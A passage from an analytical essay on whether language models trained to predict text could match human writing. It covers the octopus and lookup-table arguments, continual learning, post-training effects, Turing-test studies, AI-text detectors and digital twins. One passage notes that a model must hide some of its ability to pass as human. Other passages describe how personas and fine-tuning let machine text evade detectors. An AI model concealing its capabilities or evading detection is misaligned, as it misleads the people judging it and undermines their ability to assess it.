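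They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that, a figure that comes from extending fitted curves to infinity twice. An ensemble they actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. The final model doesn't have to be large. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained on the real text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight models, kept 83% of that ensemble's advantage.

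Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted $A/D^{\alpha} + E$ to each method's best losses. The exponents were all 0.23 or 0.24, and the values of $E$ lay between 1.89 and 1.96. If two methods share the same $\alpha$ and $E$, switching to the better one has the same effect at every scale as multiplying the amount of text by $(A_2/A_1)^{1/\alpha}$. With a multiple of 5.17, 300 trillion tokens would be as useful as about 1,550 trillion. That would nearly close the gap under one of the two Chinchilla fits and barely change it under the other. But this calculation assumes that a multiple measured on at most 1.6 billion tokens still holds with nearly 200,000 times as much text.

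Most of the excess loss also remained with unlimited computation. If $E$ is about 1.9, the standard method had an excess loss of about 1.8 nats per token on 200 million tokens, and the best method removed a third of it. Better methods might remove more. Solomonoff's theorem sets a limit on excess loss that depends on the unknown $K(\mu)$, and this limit could be far lower. But no method can recover facts that have left no trace in the text.

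### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that text leaves out meaning and that more text wouldn't supply it. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to convey. These intents concern something outside language. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it, but a language model is trained only on the expressions.

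In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus fails here. When they gave GPT-2 a similar prompt, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

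Bender and Koller claim that the octopus doesn't understand the messages, even when its replies are good, and that its replies will eventually be wrong. They contrast their position with John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese questions. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect and denied that there was any understanding. Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive Turing test, regardless of what passing one would show.

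Good outputs can't refute the claim about understanding. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate using separate collections of text in two languages, without example translations. They write that if these programs became as good as ones trained on real translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Guerzhoy accordingly classifies this claim under category errors and the claim about wrong replies under learnability. Bender (2024) still maintained in a talk that modelling the distribution of word forms is nothing like understanding. Only the claim about wrong replies matters to whether a model can reproduce human text.

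### Would the replies go wrong?

Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world. A lookup table would have to do this, but a learner that finds patterns can answer messages it has never seen. GPT-3 did so with the additions that Bender and Koller had thought no model trained purely on text could solve.

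The island story also gives the octopus unusually little to learn from, because its entire corpus is two people's chat. If A and B never discussed bears, nothing in it shows how to fight one. Web text includes advice on bear attacks, survivors' accounts and instructions for lashing sticks together. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of form is irrelevant, since the octopus may listen for as long as it likes. This would be decisive if form carried no information about the world, but the messages carry some because what B says depends partly on what the world is like.

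Guerzhoy made a reply of this kind in 2024, comparing the octopus with a physicist. Physicists have never seen an electron. They have instrument readings that many theories could explain, and they prefer a simple theory that also predicts new readings. In the same way, the simplest account of a large corpus might include ropes that hold weight and coconuts that fall. The comparison is imperfect because physicists design experiments to distinguish between rival theories, while the octopus only listens until it cuts the cable. Its data may never include the message that would distinguish between two accounts of what "rope" is.

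If two accounts of the world predict the same text in every possible conversation, they lead to the same replies, so the octopus doesn't need to choose between them. The difference could matter to whether the octopus understands, but A could never detect it through the cable. The octopus's imitation could fail when two accounts fit all the messages so far but predict different text in a later conversation.

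Two of Bender and Koller's other tests differ in whether a judge who communicates only in text could run them. In the first, a model trained on English text and a separate, unlinked collection of photographs has to say how many dogs are jumping in a photograph. They consider this impossible, but a text-only judge couldn't show the model a photograph. In the second, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, has to work out what a program does when it runs. A judge could ask this in text. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which might state that `add(3, 5)` should return 8. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise unit tests. That seems wrong for a next-token predictor, which has a higher loss if it predicts 7 instead of 8, even if it wasn't built to recognise unit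 tests.

### What we can prove about meaning from text

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of clue. Its learner can check whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the information that a statement like "`add(3, 5)` equals 8" provides. The learner is never given the values. It must assign each expression an internal representation so that expressions with the same meaning have matching representations.

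The learner can do this if every expression has the same value in all contexts, as in plain arithmetic. It lists all expressions in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, and represents each one by the first expression on the list that equals it. Both "3 + 5" and "2 × 4" then become "8". If the value can depend on context, as the value of a variable does in a program, the task can become uncomputable. Roughly, this is because two expressions may agree in every context the learner has checked and differ in the next one.

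The theorem requires representations that are right in every context, including absurd ones, for every language in a class. A model that reproduces human text needs to be right about only one language, in the contexts that people or judges produce, and it can make a few mistakes. So although human language depends heavily on context, the theorem gives Bender and Koller weaker support than it seems to.

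The other result is more encouraging. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, considered speakers who try to be informative and don't waste words. Someone who has just written "I own two cats" has little reason to add "I own a cat", because the first sentence entails the second. The rarity of the pair is therefore evidence about what the sentences mean. For sentences $x$ and $y$ from such speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

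$$\frac{p(x \text{ then } y)}{p(x \text{ then stop})} = \frac{p(y \text{ then } y)}{p(y \text{ then stop})}$$

The right side measures how willing speakers are to repeat $y$ immediately after saying it, when it is certainly redundant. If they are equally unwilling to add $y$ after $x$, then $x$ already implies it. A perfect predictor of these speakers' text would therefore contain every fact about which sentences entail which.

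Real people repeat themselves and spell out consequences. In a 2024 follow-up, Merrill and other colleagues found that a similar test could detect entailment from real language models' probabilities better than chance, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. So the distribution of text carries information about meaning, although the proof was wrong about how people put it there. Entailment is a relation between sentences, so detecting it leaves open whether the word "cat" connects to actual cats. Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still maintain their claim about understanding.

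They also argue from how children learn language, citing reports that Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German, and that babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from a live speaker but not from a recording. Children apparently need another person's attention. But television pairs words with pictures, so these studies count against learning from passive exposure to images at least as much as against learning from text. The studies also concern what children can learn from a few hours of exposure, while a language model is trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes.

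### What writers leave out

Some of what people perceive rarely gets into writing. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs, which are common in the world but not in text, because people seldom mention that a dog has four legs. This omission doesn't hurt a model that predicts ordinary text, since it should mention the legs as seldom as people do. It becomes a problem when a judge asks about something that everyone can see and nobody writes down, such as which of two odd shapes would roll further. The model must then infer the answer from related text, whereas a person can imagine the shapes.

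Writers also leave out most of their deliberation. The missing steps are hard to compute and may be impossible to identify, because many different trains of thought lead to the same published paragraph. A judge can't tell from the paragraph alone which one produced it, but can find out by asking what else the writer considered, if the answer has to fit the writer's later work.

Text leaves out the most information when a model has to imitate one particular person. Picking out one of eight billion people takes only 33 bits, so a few pages of letters might be enough to identify a writer whose other work the model already knows. But even 100,000 tokens of letters won't reveal the name of a teacher the writer never mentioned. A stranger would accept a plausible invented name, but the writer's sister would know it was wrong.

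### Learning over months

People also change as they write. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless its developers provide it.

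Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model can't acquire the ability to keep learning by imitating people who have it. His example is a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, adjusting its own parameters over a million moves. Suppose we train a transformer to predict the program's moves, from beginner to skilled player, and then freeze the transformer. It may play as well as the program did at the end. But over the next ten million moves, the program would keep improving and find strategies that appear nowhere in the first million. Byrnes says the transformer would not, even with all ten million moves in its context.

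Byrnes grants that Solomonoff's predictor would succeed, because the learning program is among the hypotheses it considers. So the record does contain enough information. But a frozen transformer has to reproduce, with only its temporary activations, what millions of successive parameter changes did to another network. Byrnes thinks a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to extend it to a field that the training data don't cover.

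Many people replied that the model can get around the limit on how many steps it can do in one pass by writing down what it has worked out and reading it back. Byrnes answers with another thought experiment. Suppose we remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from the training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it to extend the subject. To follow a page on eigenvectors, the model must first make sense of matrices, and it has to do this again for every token it writes because its parameters haven't changed. Its own notes only add to the text it has to make sense of, whereas a human student's notes help her because she has changed in the meantime.

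One commenter replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it would understand the new concept quickly in later passes. Byrnes doubts that any explanation could be good enough. Nobody has run the experiment, which would provide better evidence than further argument. Failure by a weaker model would not show much, though, since how much a model can take in during one pass presumably depends on its size and training.

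Another objection is that the limit Byrnes found applies to transformers, not to imitation in general. A recurrent network with a very large working memory could in principle store another learner's parameters there and update them as it reads. Byrnes agrees but doesn't believe training would ever find such a network. A commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 choices, and the network kept learning sensibly up to the 100th. This shows that imitation can transfer a learning rule. But this rule only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which is very different from developing a new field of mathematics.

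Beginning with a 2022 paper by Laskin and colleagues, researchers have also trained transformers on the complete learning histories of other programs. Byrnes says these experiments don't distinguish learning how to learn from copying the strategies those programs eventually found. He proposes cutting off the histories before the programs have finished improving, to see whether the transformer then surpasses anything it was shown. In the discussion, a defender of one such paper cited a graph as evidence that this had happened, but later agreed he had misread it.

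Developers can instead update the parameters during use, for example with a second network that converts new documents into small changes to the first. Byrnes accepts that something like this may work, but he says the learning would then come from the code that changes the parameters, and the model would not have acquired that ability by predicting human text. This is a fair point about where the ability comes from, but the source makes no difference to a judge who sees only the text.

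The objection also depends on how long the test lasts. Byrnes allows that future models might imitate what a group of brilliant people could do in a minute, because people can't build many new concepts in that time either. An evening of Turing's game is longer, but most of what a person says in it still comes from what they knew beforehand. To expose the limit, a judge would have to teach the other party an unfamiliar subject over weeks, or correspond with them for years. Diaries, collected letters and old forum accounts record some people changing over such periods, but a model can learn from these records only if its training keeps each person's writing together and in order.

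### Pictures, recordings and actions

Bender and Koller limit their argument to models that learn only from text. They accept that models trained on other data as well could learn meaning, to the extent that the extra data represent what people intend. A captioned photograph connects the word "coconut" to coconuts, and would also help with the questions about odd shapes that writing rarely answers. But it doesn't show why A brought up the coconut or what she hoped B would say, so the objection about intentions applies to pictures too. Audio adds tone of voice, which narrows down what a speaker means but doesn't fully reveal it.

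Recorded actions capture more of a writer's deliberation than finished text does. A log of every keystroke would preserve the sentences a novelist deleted and the order she wrote the chapters in. It would still omit whatever she rejected before typing, and a model that imitates her choices without access to her reasons can be subject to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

More recordings wouldn't address Byrnes's objection. The transformer in his Atari example already sees every move the learner makes, and he argues that it can't carry on the learning because its network is frozen. Letting a model act, see the results and update its parameters would address this, and would also let the octopus test its guesses about ropes. But that kind of training produces new information instead of extracting it from human records, so the claim that predicting text is enough doesn't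 cover it.

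## How closely do current systems match human text?

Developers post-train a base model to give answers that people prefer or that earn rewards for being correct, and neither aim requires it to write the way people do. A clean test of the chain-rule argument would sample from a base model at temperature 1 and ask judges to compare its text with human continuations of the same prefixes. Nearly all large recent tests instead use post-trained chatbots, often with a prompt that describes how to sound human. A chatbot may therefore be easy to recognise even if its base model was an excellent predictor, and the prompt may be part of the reason when one passes as human.

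### What post-training does to the distribution

Much of post-training works with a score, or reward, for each complete response. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, in proportion to the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one. Write $p(y)$ for the starting probability of a response $y$, $r(y)$ for its reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The distribution with the best overall score is then

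$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose people write "tea" three times in four and "coffee" otherwise, and a base model has learned these frequencies exactly. Raters slightly prefer "tea", so its reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Post-training then raises the odds of "tea" from 3:1 to $3e^2$:1, or about 22:1, and "coffee" falls from 25% of the output to about 4%. The model now matches human text less closely, because the reward doesn't depend on how often people write each word.

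Sampling at a temperature of 2.8 would restore the 3 to 1 odds in this case but distort other predictions. Where people also split 3 to 1 but the raters had no preference, the more common word's probability would drop from 75% to 60%. This may partly explain an earlier finding, cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), that changing the temperature can't recover the variety that training has removed.

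Post-training can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B at temperature 1, then grouped answers with similar wording, measured by shared pairs of words. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the post-trained model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained model. This method may have counted the same answer in two wordings as two answers, which would exaggerate the base model's variety.

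Post-training also makes it harder to tell how uncertain a model is. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to sample several answers and see how much they differ. In the Qwen test, the entropy of the ten answers fell from 2.16 to 0.83 (ten different answers would give 2.30). A model that repeats one answer ten times looks certain whether or not it is right. It also fails to reproduce the variety in human answers when people would disagree.

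Developers accept this because people like the results better. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama-3-8B gave responses to open-ended requests that were 3.15 times as diverse as the post-trained version's but scored about a sixth as high for quality. The quality scores came from a separate model trained to predict preferences, so they measure what post-training is meant to improve rather than resemblance to human writing.

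Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, dispute that post-training causes the sameness. They found that a suitable prompt alone could make a base model's answers converge much as a post-trained model's do, and that post-training data could amplify convergence but not introduce it. They conclude that models learn it in pre-training. This is compatible with the Qwen result if the prompt matters as much as the training. A prompt laid out like a request to an assistant may select a narrow part of the corpus where the answers are alike. Recent corpora also contain text that other models wrote, so even a perfect base model might reproduce some features of machine-written text.

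### Five minutes with a stranger

The best-known test of current systems is a version of Turing's game. Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then judged which was the person. The study ran 1,023 games, and the typical conversation had only eight messages.

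Every language model received a prompt to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some also received a persona, a description of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

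| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
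| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, all three models passed in the sense that interrogators could not reliably pick out the person. Interrogators did no better than chance even in the longer games, which had nearly three times as many messages.

Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games, which is too often for a perfect imitation. If its conversations had the same distribution as people's, interrogators would have chosen it half the time. Reversing their verdicts would have identified the machine in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that a machine only has to seem more human than most of them. That is a fair account of how to win Turing's game, but it means the model was matching the interrogators' idea of a person, whereas a good predictor would match the people who took part. Jones and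 Bergen also wonder whether the human players would have done as well if they had played an introverted 19-year-old, as the model did.

The interrogators mostly didn't test for the weaknesses that the theory predicts. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few tried either tactic, and those who did may simply have been more skilled. Such messages are rare in training data, so the training loss barely constrains how a model responds to them.

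*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a preregistered test in Finland, based on the hypothesis that the local language and culture would expose the machine. In 36 games, judges made 17 correct final decisions and 16 wrong ones, and stayed undecided in three. Accuracy in the decided games was close to chance, but with so few games, the result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 67%.

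### The same conversations, different judges

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's published transcripts, each with one conversation with a person and one with a machine. The automatic judges detected evidence in the text that the original interrogators often missed. The interrogators had judged about 55% of the pairs correctly, while GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine text, judged about 89% correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 about 78% and GPT-5.5 about 76%.

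The persona explains much of the difference between the judges. It cut the accuracy of Opus 4.6 from 96% to 59% and that of the human interrogators from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero did about as well with or without it. GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in the wording, which the persona apparently leaves intact. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, whose replies are obviously mechanical but don't resemble a language model's output. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time.

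The language models acting as judges were newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on similar output, so these scores could overstate how well they would do against a system released the same week. Even so, the scores show that a judge anyone can run on a computer could tell the Turing test conversations apart, although ordinary interrogators with a few minutes each could not.

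### Experienced readers

Articles give readers more evidence of authorship than chat does, but in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), ordinary readers rated news texts from six models as no more likely to be machine-made than human-written texts. Text from small open models was as hard for them to detect as GPT-4o's.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often use chatbots to write are much better at detecting machine text. Their study, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, used 150 magazine and newspaper articles and 150 articles that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro wrote for the same headlines. Four readers with little experience of using chatbots to write flagged 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, along with about 52% of the human ones. The majority vote of five readers who often wrote or edited with chatbots missed one machine article and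 flagged no human ones. The vote remained accurate when the researchers had the models paraphrase their articles or rewrite them to sound more human.

Zero errors on 150 human articles is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%. Individual experts were also less reliable than the vote. One missed all 30 articles that o1-pro had written to sound human, and another flagged 12% of the human articles. The experts' main clues were words that models use often, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", followed by formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also noticed that people keep writing "says" where a model uses synonyms.

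In Jones and Bergen's games, by contrast, frequent chatbot users did no better than anyone else. The few short messages may have contained too little of the chatbots' usual vocabulary, or the persona may have replaced it with slang. The experts' clues are also specific to particular models, and the models in this test are now about two years old.

### Detectors and the next model

Teachers and editors need detectors that hardly ever flag human writing as AI-generated, and the best commercial ones come close on ordinary prose. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts (0.02%).

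These rates depend on whether the label "mixed", which both detectors can also give, counts as an accusation of AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that on university admissions essays from before ChatGPT existed, the detectors' false-positive rates were very low for the label "AI" but much higher if "mixed" counted too.

Keeping false positives low means missing more machine-written text. Depending on the field, Pangram labelled as fully human between 26.5% and 45.2% of abstracts that language models had rewritten. It can miss even more when a model is new. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that Pangram labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as human shortly after OpenAI released the model in March 2026, but did much better after an update in May. In tests on mathematical papers for *SnapJudge* (2026), a later version of Pangram flagged at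 most a quarter of the passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the newest models.

A detector's failure to flag a machine-written text is weak evidence that the imitation is perfect, because a cautious detector flags text only when the evidence is strong. Even before the update, Pangram flagged about a third of GPT-5.4's abstracts and none of the human ones. In Cao and Vempala's terms, that is an advantage of about 0.34, which is far from indistinguishable. The improvement after the update suggests that the differences already existed but the detector had not yet learned them. The mathematical passages are harder to detect, perhaps because notation and standard phrasing leave less room for a writer's habits.

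None of this refutes the argument from prediction, because the detectors were recognising text from post-trained chatbots. A better test would be to train such a model on human writing again and see whether the signs they detected disappear.

### Models trained on a single author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, came close to running that test. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the new passage.

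For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to produce the passage from its description. Each copy thus got next-token training on one writer, starting from a post-trained chatbot. They left the original passages that the human writers were imitating out of the training data, and checked that the models didn't copy from the books.

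The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and machine imitations without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the machine's version. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
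| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models used fewer clichés, which were part of the reason the writers disliked the prompted text. Fine-tuning didn't take much text. At $25 per million training tokens, the reported costs imply roughly 1 to 11 million tokens per author, and the models trained on more text did no better than the others.

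This is the best evidence so far that the recognisable style of chatbots doesn't come from a limit of next-token prediction. A modest amount of further training on human prose removed most of the cues that two good detectors and a group of demanding readers had relied on. The detectors were presumably trained on little text from models fine-tuned this way, so they might get better at detecting it, as Pangram did with GPT-5.4.

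The experiment doesn't show that the models write like the authors. It compared them with other imitators, and didn't ask anyone to tell a machine passage from a real one by Han Kang. Each passage also followed an outline of something the author had written, so a human had already decided what should happen in it. A 450-word passage is too short to show whether a model would lose track of a plot, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say that language models could not yet keep a long narrative coherent without help. In a related experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned that they had preferred the machine's text responded by valuing writing for its process and intention instead.

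### Predicting what one person will say

Matching an author's style is easier than matching what a particular person would say. Researchers have tested this with "digital twins", language models that receive information about a real person and answer questions in their place.

Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. People don't always give the same answers twice, so researchers divide a twin's accuracy by how accurately people reproduce their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the twins scored 0.83 on a standard social survey but only 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money. A model given only demographic details, such as age and sex, scored 0.74 on the survey, so the interviews added 0.09.

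*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset for checking such claims, with answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions. The last round repeats earlier questions to measure how consistent people are. Twins built from the dataset reached an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after adjusting for that consistency. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies in which twins made from the same data correlated with their human originals at only 0.20 on average across 164 outcomes. These twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no personal information.

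High accuracy and low correlation can occur together. If 90% of people agree with a statement, digital twins that always agree are right 90% of the time but don't distinguish one person from another. Correlation measures how well the twins predict which people will disagree. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for personality questionnaires. Many models with a low average error mostly predicted a typical person's answers, and GPT-4 did better only on some traits.

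Most of the twins were post-trained models given a long prompt, so these results don't show that next-token prediction fails. The results are consistent with the earlier point that a limited record leaves much about a person undetermined. Post-training may worsen the match by making the answers for different people more alike.

Conversation with people who know the target is a harder test than a questionnaire. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built to impersonate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden players and had to pick the real author. They chose the system over a friend impersonating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the second is consistent with judges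 identifying the author anywhere from about 41% to 85% of the time.

The rules also made the impersonators harder to detect. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off a skyscraper, and could not ask questions that expose facts missing from the messages, such as what someone had given them for their birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate test in which a person's acquaintances ranked possible replies from that person, whose messages a model had used. Current methods failed with the acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

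### Competence without a human style

Chakrabarty and colleagues mention models rated 2,700 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, a level very few human programmers reach. Ability beyond the human range can reveal that a text came from a model. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who noticed that a player didn't know something any AI would know. To pass as human, a model has to hide some of its ability, like the machine in Turing's example that gets a sum wrong.

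Conversely, a program can seem human with almost no ability. ELIZA fooled interrogators in 23% of the five-minute games and GPT-4o without a persona in 21%, although GPT-4o can write a working program and ELIZA only rearranges what people type. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

More capable models are also better at detecting AI text, so each new generation's writing faces stronger judges. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models read 860 documents and judged whether an AI had written the prose of each one and whether an AI had supplied the ideas. Random guessing gets both answers right 25% of the time. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of the documents and GPT-5.2 for 59%. The newest models reached about 91% and almost never attributed human writing to AI.

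## If the outputs did match, what would follow about competence and thought?

Suppose expert programmers couldn't tell a model's code from a colleague's, and historians couldn't tell its essays from another historian's. This would be much better evidence that the model is competent, meaning that it can do the work, than that it thinks.

### From matching work to competence

The Direct Approach only needs competence. Sempere illustrates its assumption with a git repository, the stored history of a programming project. If we can't tell whether an expert or an AI produced the repository, we can conclude that the AI can program. The inference is reasonable because the repository contains the work itself, and code that runs correctly is useful regardless of who wrote it.

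How much a match shows about competence depends on the judge, which is why Barnett and Besiroglu specify a trained expert and a long stretch of work. A failure to match doesn't show incompetence, because a superhuman model could be easy to recognise, as Barnett points out in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*.

Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and that such a machine could lose his imitation game. He thought this needn't trouble us if some machine could play the game well. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but seemed "near enough for our present purposes".

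### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues that matching a person's outputs isn't enough to make a machine intelligent. Block imagines a team that lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, and a machine that stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

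Block compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He doesn't require the processing to be like ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved as we do but their minds worked very differently.

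Block's machine is a serious problem for the inference from matching outputs to thought, but a much less serious one for the inference to competence. Its lookup table would give someone an hour of Aunt Bertha's advice, and a table of expert programmers' replies would supply working code. The competence would stop at the end of the hour because the table contains no replies beyond that point.

McDermott doesn't accept that the table is obviously mindless. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that works the way a mind does, another program could convert it into a table by working out its reply at every point in every possible conversation. Programmers often store answers in advance to save time, and we don't usually say that this makes a program do something different. On this view, the table is an optimised version of an intelligent program, with the same intelligence but a shorter life.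 McDermott adds that it is a mistake to compare a person with the simple lookup procedure instead of with the whole table.

This weakens Block's appeal to intuition but doesn't refute him. One could say that all the thinking happened when the original program filled in the table, and that looking up the results isn't thinking, just as playing a recording isn't singing. McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand.

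*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block designed the machine to reply sensibly to anything a judge could type in the time allowed, so the difference in behaviour would have to be one that a single test doesn't reveal. McDermott describes one such difference. If each message has a single stored reply, two judges who typed the same messages and compared notes would find that their conversations were identical.

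### Could a smaller machine do it?

Nobody could build the table. Block cites an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could therefore go $10^{1500}$ ways. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters holds about $10^{12}$ bits, so it couldn't store one bit for each possible opening sentence. If it replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, it must compute most of its replies from patterns that many conversations share.

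Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. McDermott reports Copeland and Proudfoot's answer that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in the game in the actual world thinks, and a machine that can't exist is no counterexample to that. This is a good answer if we treat the test as evidence. A doctor can infer measles from a rash even though some logically possible disease would cause the same rash.

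We could also add a size limit to the test. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a program should have to compress its information about the world. Block discusses a related proposal that defines intelligence as replying sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He points out that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted his main claim, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine.

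Block also describes machines that might meet the condition and still not think. One computes the movements of every particle in your body and types whatever your fingers would have typed. A more practical one simulates your neurons, and another applies a complete theory of your psychology. Block thinks these machines would calculate what you would say without having your thoughts, but he calls them only "arguably" unintelligent and admits that his case is incomplete. Many people would say a working simulation of all your neurons does think.

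The size argument rules out stored conversations and makes competence on new inputs much more plausible, but it doesn't determine what the model computes. The transformer that gave good taxi directions from an incoherent map of Manhattan was also compact. Block also suggests that a program might fool people without a large table, since a modest one combined with conversational tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people would in a long, boring test.

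### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained to match human text need not stop improving once it reaches the ability of the people who wrote the text. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) A writer only has to produce a sentence, whereas a predictor has to give a high probability to the particular words the writer chose.

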